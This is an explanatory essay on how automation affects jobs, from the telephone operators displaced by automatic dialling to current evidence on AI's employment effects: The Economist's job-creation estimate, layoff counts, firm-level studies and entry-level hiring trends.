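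*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched to telephone dialling at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until 1939. The study covers more than 2,800 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 switched by 1940. Most of these 261 cities converted all at once, which makes the effect easier to see than that of robots, which firms buy gradually.

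When a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The lost jobs made up nearly 2 per cent of employment among young, white, American-born women, the group that AT&T mostly hired. Because operators often stayed only briefly, the change may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 per cent of women in some age groups.

Such a sudden loss does not appear in the national figures. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. The network was growing, so cities that had not yet automated needed more operators while others were dismissing them. The number of operators running switchboards for other employers also rose, from about 6,000 in 1920 to 41,000 in 1940.

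Young women who reached working age after the switch were just as likely to have jobs as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard, or worked in restaurants, which often paid less. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that young women's wages fell overall, although wage data from this period are limited.

Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because employers found new work for women who would once have worked for AT&T. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in those cities. Cheaper telephone calls do not seem to explain the new jobs, because mechanical switching had little effect on productivity. The comparison between cities allows for growth in office work that was common to all of them, so it is fairly good evidence that automation helped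 to create the jobs. But young women found it harder to replace the lost jobs in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression.

The women who were already operators did worse. Many women had married and changed their names, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next. They compared operators with similar working women in the same neighbourhood, then compared the results between cities that switched and cities that did not.

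Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later if their city had switched. The effect on younger operators was smaller and less certain. Among operators of all ages who were still working, those in cities that switched had moved to occupations that paid about 5 per cent less on average, while those in other cities had moved to occupations that paid 8 per cent more. The pay figures compare typical pay in each occupation, not what each woman earned.

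A US Department of Labor survey from the time covered 78 of these women in two cities. A year after losing their jobs as operators, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries. Many of them had been unemployed in the meantime or had taken a cut in pay.

For later groups of young women, jobs gained elsewhere roughly offset those lost at the switchboard. But some older operators never found comparable work, so an economist who looked only at young women's employment could underestimate the harm from automation. England's hand-loom weavers had also suffered for decades without a fall in the number of looms.

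In Germany, by contrast, manufacturing workers often kept their jobs and moved to new tasks, while young people had to look for work outside the factories. AT&T's operators had few other jobs to move to within the company because machines had taken over most of their work. Whether automation hurts current or future workers therefore seems to depend partly on whether employers have other work for their current staff, and partly on how costly it is to dismiss them.

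### What reviews of the evidence conclude

Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos reviewed 127 studies of technology and employment in *Technology and Jobs* (2023). They concluded that job creation more than offset displacement overall, although low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers often lost out. The review covers several kinds of technology and about four decades of evidence, so its conclusion does not depend on studies of robots alone or of any one country.

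We cannot work out how many jobs were gained or lost by counting the studies that find gains and those that find losses. A study that finds growth at firms adopting robots and a study that finds losses across a region each count once, even if the adopters grew by taking business from other firms in that region. Ten studies that find growth at adopters would not outweigh one good estimate of a national job loss.

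*Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups*, a later summary, is more cautious and calls the evidence inconclusive. It reports that studies of regions and industries have found positive, neutral and negative effects on employment. Firm-level studies more often find that adopters grow, but often at the expense of competitors. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much business adopters take from other firms, which more studies of adopters alone cannot settle.

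## What do direct and total counts show for artificial intelligence?

Most people had no access to a capable AI chatbot until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so evidence on current AI covers only about four years. Most studies find little change in total employment, and several find fewer young people in jobs whose tasks AI can do. A well-known estimate suggests AI has created about five times as many American jobs as it has removed, but the estimate's figures for gains and losses measure very different things.

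### The Economist's million jobs

The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had created around one million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers had attributed to AI since mid-2023 (*The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*). Most of that estimate seems to come from two calculations.

| Group | Jobs above trend | Trend used |
|---|---|---|
| Five industries that build and equip data centres, since 2023 | 320,000 | Construction and manufacturing |
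| Engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists, since 2022 | 730,000 | All professional jobs |
| Total | 1,050,000 | |

The Economist acknowledged that AI did not create all the jobs in either group. But it credited AI with about 95 per cent of them if the million is the sum of these two figures. The groups also overlap, because one is a set of industries and the other a set of occupations. An electrical engineer at a transformer factory, for example, could appear in both.

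The Economist also cited LinkedIn's estimate that employers created nearly half a million data-centre jobs and about 640,000 AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025. It also cited Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, who estimated that about 1 per cent of professional jobs, or on the order of one million, would not exist without AI. Those figures imply 100 million professional jobs, equal to about three-fifths of all American workers, so either "professional" is defined very broadly here or the million has been rounded up a lot.

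These counts add less support than they seem to. Levanon's data come mostly from LinkedIn career histories, so the two sources are not independent. Both counts are also gross, meaning they don't subtract jobs lost elsewhere. If a programmer leaves a bank for an AI start-up and the bank doesn't replace her, there is one more AI job but the same number of jobs overall. If a company changes a data scientist's title to "AI engineer", the count may rise even though nobody has changed jobs.

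### What would have happened without AI?

The figure of 730,000 assumes that, without AI, technical professions would have grown at the same rate as professional jobs in general, which include teaching and nursing. But software jobs were growing faster than most others long before ChatGPT. For example, if the technical professions had 5 million workers in 2022 and would have grown 2 percentage points a year faster than other professions even without AI, they would be about 400,000 jobs above the trend after four years.

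The estimate that AI created 730,000 jobs could also be too low, because without AI the technical professions might have done worse than other professions. The comparison starts in 2022, near the end of a pandemic hiring boom, and job postings for software developers fell markedly in 2022 and 2023.

AI can also change the trend, which would lead the method to count job losses in some professions as gains in others. If AI eliminated 1 per cent of jobs in non-technical professions, the expected growth of the technical professions would fall by about a percentage point, and a technical workforce of 5 million would appear to have gained about 50,000 more jobs.

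The data-centre figure has the same problem if building data centres draws workers away from other construction. Suppose the five industries employ 2 million people, the rest of construction and manufacturing employs 18 million, and neither group would have grown without AI. If 100,000 people move from the larger group to the smaller one, total employment stays the same. But the larger group shrinks by 0.6 per cent, so the five industries end up with about 111,000 more jobs than if they had followed that group's trend.

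Some of this crowding out is probably happening. Advertised pay for installation and maintenance jobs at data centres is about 40 per cent higher than for comparable jobs elsewhere, according to figures from the jobs website Indeed cited by The Economist. In the year to June 2026, average hourly earnings rose by nearly 8 per cent among electrical contractors and more than 13 per cent in electrical-equipment manufacturing. Employers who have to raise pay this quickly are competing for people who already have work, much as Nottingham's lace-machine builders competed for Birmingham's clockmakers. Higher pay should eventually attract new electricians, but they take years to train.

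The Economist counts these jobs without separating building work from permanent posts. It cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that annual spending on AI equipment, data centres and power is about $500 billion higher than in 2022. Spending on data-centre construction alone exceeds $75 billion a year, up nearly 60 per cent from a year earlier. If construction spending levelled off, so would the number of builders, and if it fell, many of them would have to find other projects. The finished data centres would still employ technicians, and the AI running in them could continue to take over office tasks. The boom could last for years, and some of the jobs will outlast it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects utilities to be the fastest-growing large sector until 2035.

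### Layoffs, and people never hired

The 200,000 layoffs come from announcements that the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks. Employers announced about 16,000 AI-related cuts a month in 2026, or roughly 128,000 by the end of August. They announced the other 72,000 or so over the previous two and a half years, about 2,400 a month. Even the 2026 rate is less than 1 per cent of the 1.7 million workers American employers let go in a typical month.

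Some of the increase may reflect what employers choose to say about their layoffs. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that economists and industry leaders are sceptical of many of these announcements. Some companies seem to be undoing pandemic-era hiring, and others want to free up cash to invest in AI. Layoffs made to fund AI investment are an indirect effect of AI, because AI has not taken over the workers' tasks.

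The bigger problem is that layoff counts leave out people employers never hired. Human-resources executives told researchers that AI was affecting employment more through merged roles and avoided hiring than through dismissals, according to SIEPR.

This omission could be large, judging by The Economist's own figures. Since the start of 2023, the number of customer-service workers has dropped by about a tenth, and the number of secretaries and administrative assistants by about 15 per cent. If each group started with 2 million people, that is a loss of 500,000 jobs. AI did not cause all of these losses, since secretarial work was already declining, but the figure of 200,000 is clearly not a full count. The Economist says the new jobs appear to more than offset weaker hiring in back offices, but it gives no number for that weaker hiring.

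The gains would exceed 200,000 lost jobs if at least 19 per cent of the 1.05 million jobs were created by AI and did not simply take workers from other employers. For 500,000 lost jobs, the share would have to be 48 per cent. A net gain is therefore plausible, but the five-to-one ratio is not a reliable estimate of its size. A fair comparison would also have to allow for displaced workers who find other jobs.

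Asking workers directly produces much larger numbers. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 per cent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI. Applied to roughly 160 million American workers, those shares would mean about 5 million jobs lost, which is 25 times the announced layoffs, and 10 million gained, which is ten times The Economist's figure. However, people may not know why they lost a job, and they may disagree about which jobs are new. The 3 per cent also represents fewer than 40 respondents, and it leaves out graduates who never got a first job.

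Goldman Sachs' economists estimated gains and losses together and found a small net loss. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), published in April, puts the net effect at about 16,000 fewer American jobs a month over the previous year. Jobs in which AI assists people grew by about 9,000 a month more than they otherwise would have, which implies that jobs in which it replaces people lost about 25,000. (The net figure happens to match Challenger's monthly layoffs, but those are a gross count of announcements.)

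Goldman Sachs notes that this estimate does not fully capture data-centre construction or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. The 320,000 data-centre jobs reported by The Economist work out at roughly 7,500 to 10,000 a month, depending on when in 2023 the count began. If AI had created all of them without crowding out other work, they would reduce the net loss to between 6,000 and 8,500 jobs a month. Construction has grown faster recently, so the offset in the past year could be larger. Either result would be hard to see in the national total, since employers added 162,000 jobs in August 2026 alone.

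### Firms that use AI

Comparisons between firms can detect avoided hiring because they measure how many people firms employ rather than how many they dismiss. In the Danish study that found an 11 per cent gap, Bonin and colleagues projected each firm's employment from its 2021 and 2022 levels and measured how far its later employment departed from that projection. They then compared these departures between firms that adopted AI in 2023 and firms in the same industry that reported no AI use.

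The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers, where employment was about 15 per cent below its earlier trend by late 2025. Employment at larger adopters stayed on trend, though it shifted towards occupations less exposed to AI. Across adopters of all sizes, employment was 25 per cent below trend in exposed occupations and 7 per cent below in others.

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. A small firm that wanted to cut costs might have both stopped hiring and started using AI. About half of the adopters also said that AI had not yet been profitable, which is a reason to doubt that it was already doing the work of one employee in nine. But the adopters followed their earlier paths closely until 2023, and the gap was largest in occupations where AI can do the most.

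The effects were too small to show up in Denmark's total employment. Industries more exposed to AI lost jobs, but AI adoption accounted for only about a quarter of the decline. The rest occurred because those industries had more shrinking firms, whether or not the firms used AI. Attributing the whole decline to AI would therefore overstate its effect about fourfold.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) found different results in a much larger study, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, which used 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They identified companies that had adopted AI by finding job advertisements that mentioned using it, then compared those companies' foreign subsidiaries with similar subsidiaries of other companies. If a head office abroad decided that a subsidiary would use AI, the subsidiary's own prospects are less likely to explain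 the decision.

The share of junior staff fell at subsidiaries of firms that adopted AI, mainly because the subsidiaries employed more senior people. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment rose by 6.7 per cent over five years and junior employment fell by 3 per cent. Total employment also appeared to grow modestly.

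Firm size may explain much of the difference from Denmark. Companies with foreign subsidiaries are usually large, and large Danish adopters did not shrink either. The two studies also identify adopters differently. The multinational study counts firms that advertise for people with AI skills, which are already hiring, whereas the Danish survey also includes firms that only started using a chatbot. Neither study measures what happened to the adopters' competitors, so some of the multinationals' growth could be business taken from those competitors.

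*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. If output stayed constant, a 1.4 per cent rise in productivity would remove about 1.4 per cent of jobs. The executives therefore expected higher output to offset about half of this direct loss within their own firms. Their employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.

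### Young workers

The most closely watched evidence of harm comes from the records of the American payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used them to track between 3.5 and 5 million workers at the same firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three-fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent a year earlier, and older workers had no comparable gap.

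The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and it was largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The 19 per cent is a gap between the exposed and less exposed groups, not the share of young people's jobs that AI has eliminated. If a graduate who would have become a programmer manages a building site instead, the exposed group loses one worker and the less exposed group gains one. Both changes widen the gap, but the graduate still has a job. Among all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample, employment fell by about 2 per cent.

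Unemployment figures also suggest that many young people have found other work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared American graduates aged 22 to 25 with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in the young graduates' unemployment relative to the other groups in summer 2026. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the relative rise was still not significant.

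These results are consistent if AI has moved young people into different jobs more than it has left them without work. Automatic switching had that effect on later groups of women who might have become telephone operators. But the survey that Fairlie and Wu used has far fewer young workers than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest increase in unemployment. An unemployment rate also doesn't show whether a graduate who expected to write software is now waiting tables.

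Evidence from other countries is similar. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), a study by Germany's ifo Institute, found falling employment among people starting their careers in exposed occupations but stable employment overall. Australia's employment department, DEWR, found no broad upheaval from AI.

Studies of AI before ChatGPT report different effects on employment. Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues found that European occupations more exposed to AI increased their share of employment in the 2010s. Bonfiglioli et al. (2024) found lower employment in American areas with more exposure. Both findings can be true, because an exposed occupation's share of employment can grow while total employment falls.

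### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

If AI caused the decline in exposed jobs, the decline should not have begun much before people started using AI. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used American unemployment insurance records to estimate the risk of unemployment in each group of occupations. In the groups most exposed to AI, the risk began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched, and did not keep rising afterward.

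Interest rates may explain this timing, because the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, began raising them in March 2022. Exposed occupations appeared to have done much worse after ChatGPT when Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their model, but the effect was no longer significant once they allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently from other occupations.

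Unemployment insurance claims don't reliably detect avoided hiring, because a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied to the interest-rate argument in February, before the latest version of Frank and colleagues' paper. They accepted that interest rates affect employment overall but doubted that rates explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. Their August update strengthens this case, because the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Higher rates also don't obviously explain why the losses were largest where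 people use AI to replace tasks, or why older workers in the same occupations avoided them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge evidence against their interpretation. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. They describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

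AI almost certainly did not start the decline, but it may well have prolonged it. Frank and colleagues' insurance records end in October 2025 and their data on job start dates end in December 2024, so they can't rule out a larger effect since then. They also point out that AI's adoption is hard to date, because AI was improving before ChatGPT and employers may hire according to what they expect it to do next. Nobody has yet established how much of the 19 per cent gap AI caused.

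### Could AI do the new jobs too?

So far, AI seems to have changed who gets hired more than how many people work. Some AI developers expect much larger job losses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) compares such forecasts with one from 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years.

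American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, but demand for radiologists has risen. Besides reading scans, radiologists check the patient's history, decide how urgent a finding is, explain it to others and sign the report. The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in a 2026 book that most jobs are bundles of tasks like this, so AI can automate one task without automating the job. An ageing population would have needed more scans anyway, though, so radiology doesn't clearly show that AI creates jobs.

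AI's effect on employment depends partly on how much of a job it takes over. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over most of what operators did, with a tool that files an academic's expenses. The tool frees time for teaching and research, and might increase demand for academics.

If AI does half of the work in a job, each person can produce twice as much, so sales have to double to keep everyone employed.

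| Share of the work AI does | Sales needed to keep all the workers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times as much |
| 50% | Twice as much |
| 90% | 10 times as much |
| 99% | 100 times as much |
| 100% | No amount is enough |

If AI costs almost nothing and firms pass on the whole saving, a price elasticity of 1 is enough to keep all the workers, as in Bessen's model. But if AI does 90 per cent of the work, the price falls by nine-tenths, and demand has to stay that elastic until people buy ten times as much. People might want ten times as much software, but they are unlikely to want ten times as many tax returns. A task that only people can do therefore protects some jobs, but not necessarily most of them.

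How long such tasks will remain depends partly on how reliable AI is. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) presents the argument that a tool has to be nearly flawless to replace a person but can help one even if it makes mistakes. For example, an AI that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step job without an error only 37 per cent of the time, unless it can find and correct its own mistakes.

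This obstacle is shrinking quickly. The length of task that leading models can complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024, according to research that Frank and colleagues cite. At that rate, a limit of one hour would grow 16-fold in a year, to two eight-hour working days. A 50 percent success rate is too low for unsupervised work in most jobs, but the same model usually succeeds more often on shorter tasks. Anyone who expects human checking to protect jobs for decades needs a reason to think that AI will not learn to do the checking too.

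The other main hope is that AI will create new tasks for people. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) assumes that new tasks will offset 50 to 80 per cent of the jobs that AI displaces, a range based on Acemoglu and Restrepo's findings about earlier automation. Those findings could support a wider range, from about half to nearly all. But either range assumes that AI will follow the historical pattern, so neither is evidence that it will.

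The same paper counts about 1,500 American vacancies on Indeed for "AI reviewers" and 1,460 for "AI workflow designers". These jobs involve new tasks, but there are far fewer of them than announced layoffs. Counting job titles also misses new tasks within existing occupations. In one of the paper's examples, a paralegal who used to spend 70 per cent of her time reviewing documents now spends that time directing an AI agent that reviews them.

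The Economist expects more work of this kind, and suggests that people may one day supervise teams of AI agents or settle disputes between them. It notes that more than 6 million Americans work in computer occupations that did not exist before computers. But computers could not do most of that work when those occupations were new. An AI that can review documents may also learn to supervise other AIs that do the same, the possibility that Susskind and the Senate staff raised.

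The historical pattern will continue with AI only if people keep an advantage in enough tasks, and demand for those tasks grows fast enough to employ those who lose other work. Patients may prefer a human nurse, and the law may require a person to sign a medical report, even if people are no more skilled than AI at either job. People could also keep jobs that AI does better if computing power is so scarce that firms reserve it for more valuable work. Companies' spending on data centres shows that it is still scarce. But if an hour of AI work eventually costs $2, few employers will pay a person $20 for the same result.

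Lasting mass unemployment would require AI to learn new tasks about as quickly as they appear, and to do them cheaply and reliably enough for firms to use it without people. AI would also have to take over physical work, or displaced office workers could eventually move into it. And the owners of AI would have to spend their gains on things that need little human labour, because if they spent them on restaurants and home renovations, for example, those businesses would hire.

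Employers' current plans give some support to the optimists. In an experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, employers underestimated how much white-collar work AI could automate. When researchers showed them evidence of what it could do, they raised their estimates but did not change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, more training and new roles that complement AI. However, those plans depend on what employers think AI will be able to do, and their first estimates were too low.

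The jobs that AI has already created may provide an early test. Companies pay data annotators to label examples and judge models' answers, work that would hardly exist without AI. If models take over this work and annotators move to tasks that models can't yet do, the historical pattern will have held for them. But if models learn those tasks before many people are hired to do them, the new work will not offset the old.
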